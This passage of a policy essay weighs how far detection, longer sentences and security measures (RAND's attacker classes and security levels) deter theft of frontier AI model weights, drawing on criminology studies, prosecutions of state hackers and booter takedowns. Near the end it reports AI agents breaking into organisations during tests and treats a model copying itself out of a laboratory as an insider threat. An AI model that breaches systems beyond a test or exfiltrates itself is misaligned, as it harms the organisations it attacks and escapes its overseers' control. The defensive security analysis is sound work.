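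There is also evidence from outside Buenos Aires that police deter crime. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force, and robbery and other street crime rose sharply. In Washington, crime fell on days when the government raised the terrorism alert and put more police around the National Mall, although Durlauf and Nagin warn that some offenders may only have waited for the alert to end. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, where Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd had the police roughly double their patrols at some high-crime places and not at others. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent at the places with more patrols. Anthony Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of this approach, known as "hot spots" policing. Seven showed significant reductions in crime, and none showed that much crime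 had moved to neighbouring streets.

Researchers usually express the effect of police numbers on crime as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime when police numbers rise by 1 per cent. A Cato Institute research brief gives an elasticity of about −0.35 for the Buenos Aires study and a similar one in London, so 10 per cent more police would mean about 3.5 per cent less crime. In *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary used half a century of data from large American cities. They argued that errors in the official counts of officers had hidden part of the effect, and used two separate counts to correct for them. On their estimates, 10 per cent more police would mean 6.7 per cent fewer murders (an elasticity of −0.67), 5.6 per cent fewer robberies and 2.3 per cent fewer burglaries.

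Those figures include incapacitation as well as deterrence, since a larger police force also arrests more offenders. Police were also not randomly assigned to the cities. Burglary, the closest of the three crimes to stealing files, responded least.

Nagin distinguishes between police as "apprehension agents", who catch people who have already offended, and as "sentinels", whose visible presence discourages people from offending. He thinks police deter crime mostly as sentinels. Police who answered calls faster did not catch more offenders, mostly because victims had called long after the offender left, and he doubts that better detective work raises the chance of arrest much.

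This distinction makes it harder to apply the policing studies to weight theft. An officer beside a parked car would probably stop the theft as well as arrest the thief, so some of the effect comes from denial rather than fear of punishment. The closest equivalent at a laboratory is a control that blocks large data transfers and identifies whoever attempted them. An investigation that begins months after the weights were copied resembles the detective work that Nagin is doubtful about.

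### The Danish DNA register

The police studies do not show what happens when offenders become easier to identify but no easier to stop. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, comes much closer to answering this. A DNA register makes the police more likely to identify a burglar, but it does not make a burglary harder to commit or lengthen the burglar's sentence.

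In May 2005 Denmark allowed its police to register the DNA of anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. By October the share of charged men whose DNA was registered had risen from 4 to almost 40 per cent. Anker and colleagues used almost 67,000 charges to compare men aged 18 to 30 who were charged before the change with similar men charged after it. Chance largely determined whether a man was charged before or after. They estimated that registration reduced the probability that a man would be convicted of a new crime within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent, from a starting level of about 15 per cent.

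Convictions are an imperfect measure of deterrence because registration also makes the police more likely to catch a man who reoffends, which would hide some of the drop in crime. Anker and colleagues used the laboratory's processing time to separate the two effects. A DNA sample took up to four weeks to process, so a match in the register could not have helped the police charge anyone within three weeks of a crime. If these fast charges fell, the registered men must have been committing fewer crimes. Fast charges did fall, while slower ones changed little because the extra detection offset the drop in crime.

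Without registration, a man would have committed about 1.63 crimes on average over three years. Registration prevented 0.52 of them, or 32 per cent. The police would normally have solved about 40 per cent of the crimes, and Anker and colleagues calculated that registration raised the chance of detection by about 12 per cent. They divided the 32 per cent fall in crime by this 12 per cent rise to get an elasticity of about −2.7, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the chance of detection reduced crime by about 2.7 per cent.

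That number is probably too high. The 12 per cent comes from dividing the extra detections by the crimes that the men would have committed without registration, but the police can detect only crimes that happen. Dividing by the roughly 1.11 crimes that the registered men did commit gives a rise of about 17 per cent in the chance of detection and an elasticity of about −1.8. The number of extra detections is also small and uncertain, and a small error in it would change the elasticity a lot.

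Even an elasticity of −1.8 is large, because at any elasticity greater than 1 in size, catching a higher share of offenders reduces the number of people the state has to punish. Suppose the police solve 40 of 100 crimes. If they raise that rate to 44 per cent and the elasticity is −1.8, crimes fall to about 84, and the police solve 37 of them. Becker's case for severity rested partly on the expense of catching and convicting more people. If offenders respond as strongly as the Danish men did, having fewer people to convict offsets part of that expense.

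Incapacitation does not seem to explain the result. Anker and colleagues adjusted for the time that men spent in prison during the follow-up and found a similar effect. The effect on the chance of any new conviction shrank to about 5 percentage points after three years, when it was only marginally significant. The proportional effect was largest for men on their first charge, whose reconviction rate fell by 71 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the others. Fathers also responded strongly. Both results fit the idea that people with more to lose are more afraid of exposure.

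The Danish register is the best evidence that a higher chance of identification deters theft, but the register worked in favourable conditions. Every registered man knew the police had taken his DNA, and he left skin cells almost wherever he went. An employee whose company logs his use of the weights is in a similar position, since the company already has his name and can connect him to the copying. A hacker who works through other people's computers is more like a man the police have never registered.

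### Longer sentences in California and Florida

Many early studies of severity compared the number of prisoners with the crime rate. More prisoners usually went with less crime, but incapacitation could have caused that. To isolate deterrence, researchers need to compare people who are all free but face different sentences.

Under California's 1994 "three strikes" law, a person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people tried for a second such felony but convicted of a lesser offence. The two groups were alike in age, race and time already spent in prison, but those facing a third strike had an arrest rate about 20 per cent lower.

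This is good evidence that a very large increase in severity can deter crime, but poor evidence that severity is an efficient way to do it. If the third crime would otherwise have carried five years, California had to multiply the sentence by five to reduce arrests by a fifth. Helland and Tabarrok concluded that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crime it prevented. The comparison may also be imperfect because, as Durlauf and Nagin note, the people who escaped a second strike may have had better lawyers, which would change what they expected from the courts next time.

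David Lee and Justin McCrary studied offenders in Florida as they turned 18, when their expected punishment jumped but little else about them changed from one week to the next. Any fall in crime right after the birthday would have to come from deterrence, because longer sentences would not yet have kept anyone in custody for extra time. Lee and McCrary found a very small fall, which was far from statistically significant. Steven Levitt had earlier found a large one, but he measured age in whole years, so longer sentences had time to reduce crime through incapacitation.

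Teenagers are a hard test of whether harsher punishment deters, since they are probably more impatient than almost anyone else. The Florida result is what the discounting formula predicts for people with a very high discount rate, and it may not apply to a 35-year-old engineer.

Levitt and Daniel Kessler had also tried to separate deterrence from incapacitation using an older Californian law, Proposition 8 of 1982, which lengthened sentences for some repeat offenders. These offenders would have gone to prison without it, so at first the longer sentences put no additional people in prison. Kessler and Levitt attributed a 4 per cent fall in crime in the first year to deterrence, but they had used figures from every other year. When Cheryl Webster, Anthony Doob and Franklin Zimring added the missing years, they found that crime had begun to fall before the law passed and continued to fall at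 the same pace afterwards.

### The Italian pardon

The clearest evidence for severity comes from Italy. In 2006 the Italian parliament passed a pardon that released more than 20,000 prisoners who had up to three years left to serve. If a former prisoner committed a new crime within five years and received a sentence of more than two years for it, he would also have to serve the time the pardon had cancelled. Two men with the same original sentence could therefore face very different penalties for the same new crime, because one had entered prison later and had more time left.

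Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, found that each extra month of prison a freed man would face if he reoffended reduced his probability of returning to crime by 1.3 per cent. Over the first seven months, they estimated an elasticity of −0.74, which is larger in magnitude than Chalfin and McCrary's elasticities for police numbers. All the men were free, so incapacitation cannot explain the reduction.

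The design has one important weakness. Among men with the same original sentence, those with more time left to serve had spent less time in prison. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, some of the apparent deterrence may come from their shorter stays.

The results of the Italian pardon are still compatible with those from California and Florida. Nagin thinks deterrence rises quickly with the first months of a sentence and then levels off. The discounting formula has the same shape. At a rate of 20 per cent, the first year of a sentence adds 0.91 felt years, the tenth adds 0.15 and the twentieth 0.02. The Italian penalties added months to fairly short sentences, while California added decades. The pardoned Italians also knew how many months remained on their sentences, and the condition applied to them personally, so they did not need to learn the criminal code.

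If this is right, how much a heavier penalty would deter weight theft depends on the sentence thieves expect now. An engineer who expects probation or a few months may well respond to a realistic prospect of three years, but one who already expects ten years would respond much less to the prospect of 20.

### Swift and certain sanctions

If short sentences provide most of the deterrence, a court might deter people with very short ones imposed every time. David Weisburd and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with people who had not paid their court fines. Many of them paid when faced with a credible threat of imminent jail, even for a short time. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin observes that they named it after the cells rather than certainty, since the threat has to be unpleasant as well as likely.

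The best-known attempt to build a system on this idea began in Hawaii in 2004. Judge Steven Alm was dissatisfied with a probation service that let drug users break the rules many times and then sent them to prison for years. Under his programme, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), probationers took frequent random drug tests, and each violation led quickly to a few days in jail. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) ran a randomised trial with about 500 probationers. After a year, 21 per cent of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 per cent of the group on ordinary probation.

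A larger, federally funded trial did not reproduce the Hawaiian result. It covered about 1,500 probationers in one county each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) found no significant overall difference in new arrests between HOPE and ordinary probation. One possible reason is that ordinary probation in those counties was already stricter than it had been in Hawaii, which left less room for improvement. Another is that the Hawaiian programme owed much of its success to an unusually committed judge.

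The larger trial is a better guide to what other governments can expect. It weakens the broad claim that swift and certain punishment works almost regardless of its severity. It does not refute Nagin's claim about apprehension, because officers in both groups already knew who the probationers were and could find them. HOPE would be hard to copy for weight theft anyway, because it depended on testing the same people for the same offence many times a year.

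### Whose behaviour the researchers measured

The offenders in these studies had little in common with an engineer who can copy a frontier model. The Danish men were under 31, had about 11 years of schooling and earned roughly $17,500 a year on average. Almost half were out of work. The Californians had long criminal records, and the Floridians were teenagers. Anyone who applies the findings to weight theft has to guess how differently a richer, better-educated person would respond.

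An engineer has a larger career to lose than a car thief, and Danish men with clean records or children were unusually responsive to the risk of identification. Both points favour certainty. But an engineer is also probably more patient and cautious, and more likely to know the law, which favours severity. When Denmark's police disappeared in 1944, fraud rose much less than robbery, which suggests that visible policing matters less for crimes committed out of sight.

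Randomised trials of police patrols and natural experiments provide strong evidence that raising the chance of being caught reduces street crime. Longer sentences have had smaller and less consistent effects, with Italy as the main exception. To deter theft by employees of American laboratories, a government choosing between the two should therefore start with detection, as long as it also ensures that those caught face serious consequences.

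## The case that courts cannot deter thieves they cannot reach

When a laboratory identifies an employee who has copied its weights, the police can usually arrest him within days. They usually can't arrest a foreign intelligence officer, even after the laboratory identifies him, because he is in his own country, where his government protects him and his colleagues approve of the theft. People who hold the third view of weight theft therefore think that neither longer sentences nor better detection will do much to deter such a thief. They would rely instead on denial, which means making the weights harder to steal.

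### Identified but not arrested

In the earlier formula for a thief's expected loss, q × (K + c × S), both c and K are smaller when the thief works for a state. The chance that he goes to prison once identified, c, is tiny. The damage to his career, K, may be zero or even negative, since his employer ordered the theft and may promote him for it.

Suppose that investigators identify half of all thieves, and that half of the identified employees go to prison but only 1 per cent of the identified operators do. If the sentence is 15 years, an employee can expect an average of 3.75 years in prison and an operator 27 days. Identifying every operator would raise the operator's average to 55 days, and so would doubling the sentence. Certainty deters more than severity only if raising the chance of identification also raises the chance of punishment, which it hardly does for operators.

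The operator may not be the person who decides, either. His government chooses the target, and it can discipline him if he refuses. Let g be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the value of the weights to the government and C the cost of the attempt. The attempt is worthwhile if:

g × V > C

A prison sentence for the operator barely affects the value of the weights to the government, the chance that an attempt succeeds (g), or the cost of an attempt (C). Denial lowers g or raises C. If the weights are worth $1 billion to the government and an attempt costs $10 million, the defender has to push g below 1 per cent to make the expected gain smaller than the cost.

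Limiting each attempted theft to a 1 per cent chance of success is demanding, and it still doesn't make the weights safe. A laboratory can dismiss an employee who tries and fails, and a court can imprison him, but an operator beyond the court's reach can try again the following week. A hundred independent attempts at those odds give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A government that cares more about the model than about the money might well pay for that many attempts.

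### RAND's five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. The resource figures are rough upper limits.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable hacker, several weeks | $10,000 | Many professional hackers |
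| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with access | $1 million | Criminal gangs, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

OC stands for operational capacity. The employee who steals for gain belongs in OC3, the criminal hacker abroad in OC2 or OC3, and the state's operator in OC4 or OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research secrets, reprints the full definitions. Attackers in OC4 and OC5 have "legal cover" from their state, which RAND counts as a resource, like the ability to intercept communications. RAND therefore assumes that the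 law won't stop these attackers.

RAND described a matching security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. At SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, the laboratory gives fewer people access to the weights and makes them use software that hinders copying. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. It supervises everyone who enters the room and prevents even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out. It needs eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

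One of the SL4 measures, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, is a good example of denial. The weights of a large model fill terabytes. If they take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder who controlled every machine inside would need about 230 days to copy them, even if he used the whole connection and nobody noticed. By then, a model that had been some months ahead of its rivals would have lost most of its lead. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

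The experts disagreed even more about SL4 and SL5 in general. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, denial fails against the same thieves that punishment does, and a government can learn little from the third view except where not to spend its money. That conclusion is probably too pessimistic, because the most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. A laboratory that is safe from OC4 at least forces them to choose between its model and their other top priorities.

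Progress towards SL5 has been slow. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of detailed requirements on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the frontier laboratories. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their design puts the weights in "enclaves" inside a network cut off from the outside world. Each enclave sits in a single building, and any large transfer between enclaves travels on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

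It is also unclear who would pay for this protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that each further layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore stop well short of SL5. This is a good argument for public funding and a reason to doubt that denial will be ready when laboratories need it.

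### The five Chinese officers

The best-known attempt to use criminal law against state hackers began on 19 May 2014, when the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing commercial secrets from American companies. FireEye, an American security company that tracked Chinese hackers, wrote in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that the United States had never before charged another government's personnel with this kind of hacking. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution wondered whether the charges were just "a very sophisticated form of legal PR". The FBI printed the men's faces on wanted posters, but nobody appears to have arrested any of the five.

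Chinese hacking then fell sharply. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests, and saw a notable decline in their activity from mid-2014. It recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 per cent in two years.

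The timing of the decline roughly fits the indictment. MIT Technology Review put the peak, also just over 70 a month, in September 2013, eight months before the charges. If the number had begun to fall before the charges, something else started the decline. In February 2013, Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, had publicly traced years of corporate theft to the officers' unit.

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement cannot explain most of the decline in intrusions, because they had already fallen to about ten a month by then, roughly nine-tenths of the total drop. The Diplomat (2016) reported that FireEye thought the agreement had made only a small difference, and that 13 groups kept breaking into companies in America, Europe and Japan afterwards.

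China's reorganisation of its army is a better explanation. Xi was bringing scattered hacking units under central control and prosecuting officers who used state resources for private business, which may have included some of the commercial theft. American prosecutors alleged in the indictment that a state-owned company "hired" the officers' unit to build a secret database. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the 2015 agreement because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption. If he is right, some of the hackers may well have stopped because they feared Chinese investigators, who could reach them, rather than American ones.

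The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Greg Austin, a researcher on Chinese cyber policy, thought China had moved from indiscriminate "vacuum cleaner" espionage to careful theft of chosen targets. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly at its own clients. The heads of the NSA and the CIA said they were also seeing fewer attacks, so FireEye's client list doesn't explain the decline, but better concealment still could.

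FireEye credited a mixture of military reform, public exposure and American pressure. That seems reasonable, although no one can separate their effects because the three happened together and there is no comparable case. Even if the indictment mattered a good deal, it probably worked by embarrassing the Chinese government and making sanctions more believable, which the Obama administration was openly preparing in the weeks before Xi's visit. A longer maximum sentence would have added nothing to that pressure.

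The precedent is weaker still for model weights. In 2014 the American government objected to spying for the benefit of particular companies, but treated spying for national security as something all states do. MIT Technology Review wrote that there was little doubt China was still working hard to steal plans for fighter aircraft. A government that wants a frontier model for its army or intelligence service would probably treat the weights as a national security target, like the aircraft plans.

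### Two men who travelled

A thief whose government protects him at home can still be arrested when he travels abroad. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, went to Belgium in April 2018 to meet an engineer from GE Aviation, and the Belgian police arrested him. Belgium extradited him to the United States that October. Fortune (2018) described the case as one of the first in which a Chinese operative indicted in the United States for economic espionage would stand trial. Radio Free Asia's *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange* (2024) recounts that a jury convicted him in 2021 of trying to steal the design of an engine fan. The judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

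Xu served about a third of his sentence. President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange that freed three Americans held in China (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*). Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Releases 3 Americans it Imprisoned for Years* quotes a Chinese spokeswoman's announcement that three citizens had "returned to the motherland safe and sound". Xu's roughly six and a half years in custody were a serious punishment, but an operator who expects his government to trade for him has little reason to care whether the judge gives him 20 years or 30.

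A long sentence might matter more as a bargaining chip than as a deterrent. The United States got three people back for Xu and two others, and might have got less if he had been due for release. Such exchanges also give China a reason to hold Americans it can trade later.

Xu Zewei's case is more recent and remains unproven. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025 as he left a plane from China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*. American prosecutors accuse him of stealing COVID-19 research from universities in 2020 and of joining the HAFNIUM campaign, in which hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers. The FBI counts more than 12,700 American victims of that campaign. Prosecutors allege that officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau directed Xu, who worked for the private contractor Shanghai Powerock.

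An Italian court ruled in April 2026 that Italy could extradite Xu, and Giorgia Meloni's government decided to extradite him, according to Bloomberg's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026). He reached Houston that month. Xu pleaded not guilty and insists that the Italians detained the wrong man, according to Cluley's *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (2026). The Houston court scheduled a jury trial for 6 July 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026), but it is unclear whether the trial went ahead. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large in April.

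Brett Leatherman of the FBI said the extradition showed that the bureau's "reach extends globally", as quoted in KRIS-TV's *Chinese national extradited to the US to face charges*. That description is generous, because the reach depended on Xu's choice of destination and on the consent of an Italian court and government. The arrest also came more than five years after the first alleged intrusion. To someone who discounts the future at 20 per cent a year, a five-year delay makes any sentence feel about 60 per cent shorter.

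### What an arrest does to the others

Nobody seems to have measured how arrests like these affect other hackers, so we have to infer the effects from their circumstances. The most obvious effect is on travel. A man who has worked for a contractor like Powerock now has a reason, perhaps for the rest of his life, to avoid Italy, Belgium and any other country that might send him to the United States. Confinement to one large country is much milder than prison, but it applies to everyone who fears being on a list, and the American government doesn't have to catch them.

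Prosecutors have to choose between deterring a hacker from travelling and trying to arrest him. The five army officers knew from their wanted posters that they risked arrest if they travelled. The Justice Department kept Xu Zewei's indictment sealed until Italy had arrested him, so he did not know about the charges when he flew there. A sealed indictment cannot deter the person it names, but the possibility of one may worry hackers who have not been publicly named. To deter many hackers from travelling, prosecutors should probably use both public and sealed indictments, and publicise each arrest.

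Exposure may harm a contractor's career more than an intelligence officer's. An officer already accepts secrecy and limits on his movements, and exposure abroad may do him no harm at home. A contractor is closer to Becker's thief. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese National Extradited Over Silk Typhoon Cyber Campaign*, American officials say that such contractors work for profit as well as for the Chinese government, and sell data the government doesn't want. A skilled programmer could earn a living elsewhere, and might later hope to study abroad or join an international company.

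The threat of arrest makes recruitment more expensive if operators demand higher pay for what they give up. Suppose each wants an extra $20,000 a year. An OC4 operation with 100 people and a budget of $10 million would cost another $2 million, a noticeable increase of 20 per cent. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people and a budget of $1 billion would cost another $60 million over three years, an increase of 6 per cent that the states laboratories fear most would hardly notice.

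Arrests also remove little hacking capacity. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Imprisoning one of them protects a laboratory only if he had skills that his colleagues lacked.

### The link within reach

The best reply to the third view is that a state often cannot steal alone. Xu Yanjun's operation depended on people in the United States. One of them, Ji Chaoqun, was serving eight years in an Indiana prison for acting as an unregistered Chinese agent when the 2024 exchange freed him too, according to ABC7 Chicago. The GE Aviation engineer whom Xu went to Belgium to meet lived in Ohio and was by then cooperating with the FBI, which let investigators reach Xu even though American courts had no power over him in China.

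Chinese intelligence still needs such people. In November 2026 an American army sergeant admitted conspiring to pass classified defence information to recipients connected to China (Miller, 2026, *Active-duty Army sergeant pleads guilty in China-linked intelligence case*). Brokers can be prosecuted too. In October a contractor linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, pleaded guilty in a scheme to send servers with advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) put the value of the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion. The contractor broke export controls and did not steal a model, but a state that steals weights also needs chips to run them, and may use the same kind of middleman.

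These convictions show that courts can punish the people a state relies on, but they are not evidence of deterrence, since each defendant knew the risk and took it. That evidence has to come from research on ordinary offenders, which suggests that people with careers and families to lose do respond to the chance of being identified.

A state can overcome an employee's fear with money or threats. Even with a 20 per cent chance of identification, the engineer in the earlier example had an expected cost of less than $3 million, which an intelligence agency with $10 million to spend could easily cover. If the agency threatens his relatives, he may fear prison less than what could happen to them. RAND lists extortion among the methods of attack, alongside bribery and placing a candidate in a job at the laboratory. But every approach to an employee carries a risk that he will report it, and that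 risk grows if he believes his employer would find him out anyway.

Denial should make this reply stronger over time. A team in another country may be able to steal weights from an internet-connected machine without help. If the laboratory moves the weights to an isolated network, the team usually needs someone who can enter the building or who supplies its equipment, although RAND also lists digital attacks on isolated networks. Better defences against distant hackers make theft depend more on people the police can arrest. Governments that invest in denial therefore have more reason to keep punishing insiders, and the two policies are less opposed than supporters of the third view sometimes suppose.

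### Intrusions by AI agents

In 2026 some intruders were AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A court cannot imprison an agent, so a legal threat can influence only the people who build, test and supervise it. Those people would be hard to convict of computer fraud, which requires intent, if their agents broke out of a test by accident. A duty to contain agents, with penalties for carelessness, would suit such cases better. Thiergart and colleagues class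 a model that tries to copy itself out of a laboratory as a kind of insider, and expect most defences against states to work against it too.

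## Whether the findings hold for computer crime and business crime

A car thief may act on impulse, but stealing model weights takes planning. That could make a weight thief either more or less responsive to long sentences than a car thief.

### Two expectations about planners

People who plan a crime for months have time to look up the penalty and weigh it against the profit, so a long sentence might deter them more than it deters burglars. But they also spend that time working out how to avoid being caught, and if they trust their plan, the sentence hardly matters to them because they don't expect to serve it.

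Which expectation is right depends on the risk he thinks he is running. Let G be his gain from the theft and L his loss if he is punished. If he cares only about averages, he steals whenever he believes the chance of punishment is below:

G / L

With a gain of $2 million and a loss of $20 million, people are deterred if they put their risk of being caught above 10 per cent. Doubling the loss lowers that threshold to 5 per cent, but the only additional people it deters are those who put their risk between 5 and 10 per cent. An engineer who puts his risk at 1 per cent would still steal until the loss reached $200 million. An alarm he knows about might raise his estimate to 15 per cent, which would deter him at the original loss of $20 million.

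Planners can also respond to a heavier penalty by spending longer covering their tracks, which lowers the chance of catching them.

### Sentences and takedowns in the booter market

Researchers have measured denial-of-service attacks unusually well for a computer crime. These attacks flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell them, typically for $10 to $20 a month, to people who couldn't launch their own. Many booters bounce their traffic off other people's badly configured servers. Researchers run decoy servers of the same kind and can count the attacks that pass through them.

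Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used these counts to compare several police and court actions. They modelled weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and a rising trend, and found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected number. They then matched each period to an event.

| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
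|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over the vDOS booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences an author of Mirai, software that hijacks devices for attacks (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
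| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The largest fall came after a sentencing, but Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect. Other events may have disrupted the market at the time of the Mirai sentencing. The falls were also unrelated to the severity of the sentences. The vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence, and the Mirai author received six months of home confinement, community service and an $8.6 million restitution order. But no significant fall followed the 24-month sentence that a British court gave the operator of another booter, Titanium Stresser, in April 2017.

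This is only weak evidence against severity, because there were few cases and none involved a sentence near the ten years that a weight thief could face. Readers who see news of a sentence also learn that the police caught somebody, so the effect of the news could come from certainty as easily as from severity. Collier and colleagues cite research by Isak Ladegaard that suggests a different response in online drug markets, where sellers' revenue appeared to rise after high-profile sentences.

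The method can also link a fall in attacks to the wrong event. There were about a dozen notable events in less than three years, so a researcher who starts from a fall will often find one that fits. Some events also overlapped. During the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter market, police in several countries arrested 34 suspected booter users and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects. Fear of arrest may explain part of the fall that is attributed in the table to the market's closure.

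The two longest falls are not clear evidence of deterrence, even if the police action caused them. Closing a booter is mostly a form of denial, because customers can no longer buy attacks from it whether or not they fear the police. Closing the forum where customers find the booter is also mostly denial.

### What happened after later takedowns

The police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI seized the domains of 48 large booters, about half of those operating, and American and British police arrested seven people. A second wave of seizures followed in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects using four sets of attack data, along with traffic to the seized sites and messages on forums and chat channels.

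The first wave reduced attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, but for six weeks at most. Vu and colleagues treat even that as an upper limit, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. The second wave had no significant effect. Just over half of the booters seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all those seized in the second returned within a few days. The revived sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, yet the number of attacks recovered, perhaps because new booters opened or customers found other ways to attack.

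The totals understate how much the operators responded. Twenty-three of the 48 booters seized in the first wave never came back. The day after the seizures, one operator wrote that his income was illegal, risky and unsustainable, and others offered their source code for sale or looked for programming work. Forum users also seemed to think arrest was more likely than they had five years earlier. So some of the people selling attacks were probably deterred, but others replaced them.

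The second wave may have failed because of selection. Most of the domains seized in May 2023 belonged to booters that had already returned once, so the police were threatening the people who had been least deterred the first time. Weight thieves may also divide into casual and determined ones. If so, a threat that discourages the casual ones will appear to stop working once only the determined ones are left.

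In April 2026 the police turned to the customers and began warning more than 75,000 people they had identified as users. *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026) reports that authorities also shut down 53 more domains, arrested four suspects and obtained data on over three million user accounts. According to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026), Europol says the campaign is now in a "prevention phase", with search adverts aimed at young people and warnings attached to payment records. A personal warning is a better test of certainty than a takedown, because it tells the offender that the police know who he is. No evaluation of these warnings appears to have been published yet.

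### Police adverts

The cheapest measure in the first evaluation seemed to work well. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show adverts to people in the UK who searched for booters. The adverts said that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing throughout 2017 but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues thought the adverts had kept new customers out of the market.

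They didn't regard this as deterrence in the usual sense. Many booter users believed that buying an attack was harmless and practically legal, and the adverts corrected that belief. An engineer at an AI laboratory already knows that he may not sell its weights, so he would learn nothing from a similar advert, but he might from a notice describing how the laboratory records access to the files.

Later campaigns did not reproduce the British result. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, studied seven campaigns in six European countries during 2021 and 2022. They compared the change in attacks on each country with the change in three or four similar countries that had no campaign. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 per cent in Portugal and rose by 30 per cent during one of the Dutch campaigns.

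Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that British police were also visiting potential offenders at home during the original campaign, so the visits may have caused some or all of the adverts' apparent effect. This is plausible, partly because the adverts reached few people. In January 2018 they appeared about 12,700 times and received 517 clicks. If the visits did cause the fall, the British result is evidence that the fear of being identified deters offenders.

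However, the European study can't rule out a useful effect. With so few countries to compare, even an estimated fall of 27 per cent in Denmark was not statistically significant. The study also counted attacks on each country rather than attacks by its residents. In leaked records from one booter, only 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so a campaign that discouraged Dutch customers would not have affected the rest.

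### Warning banners on decoy computers

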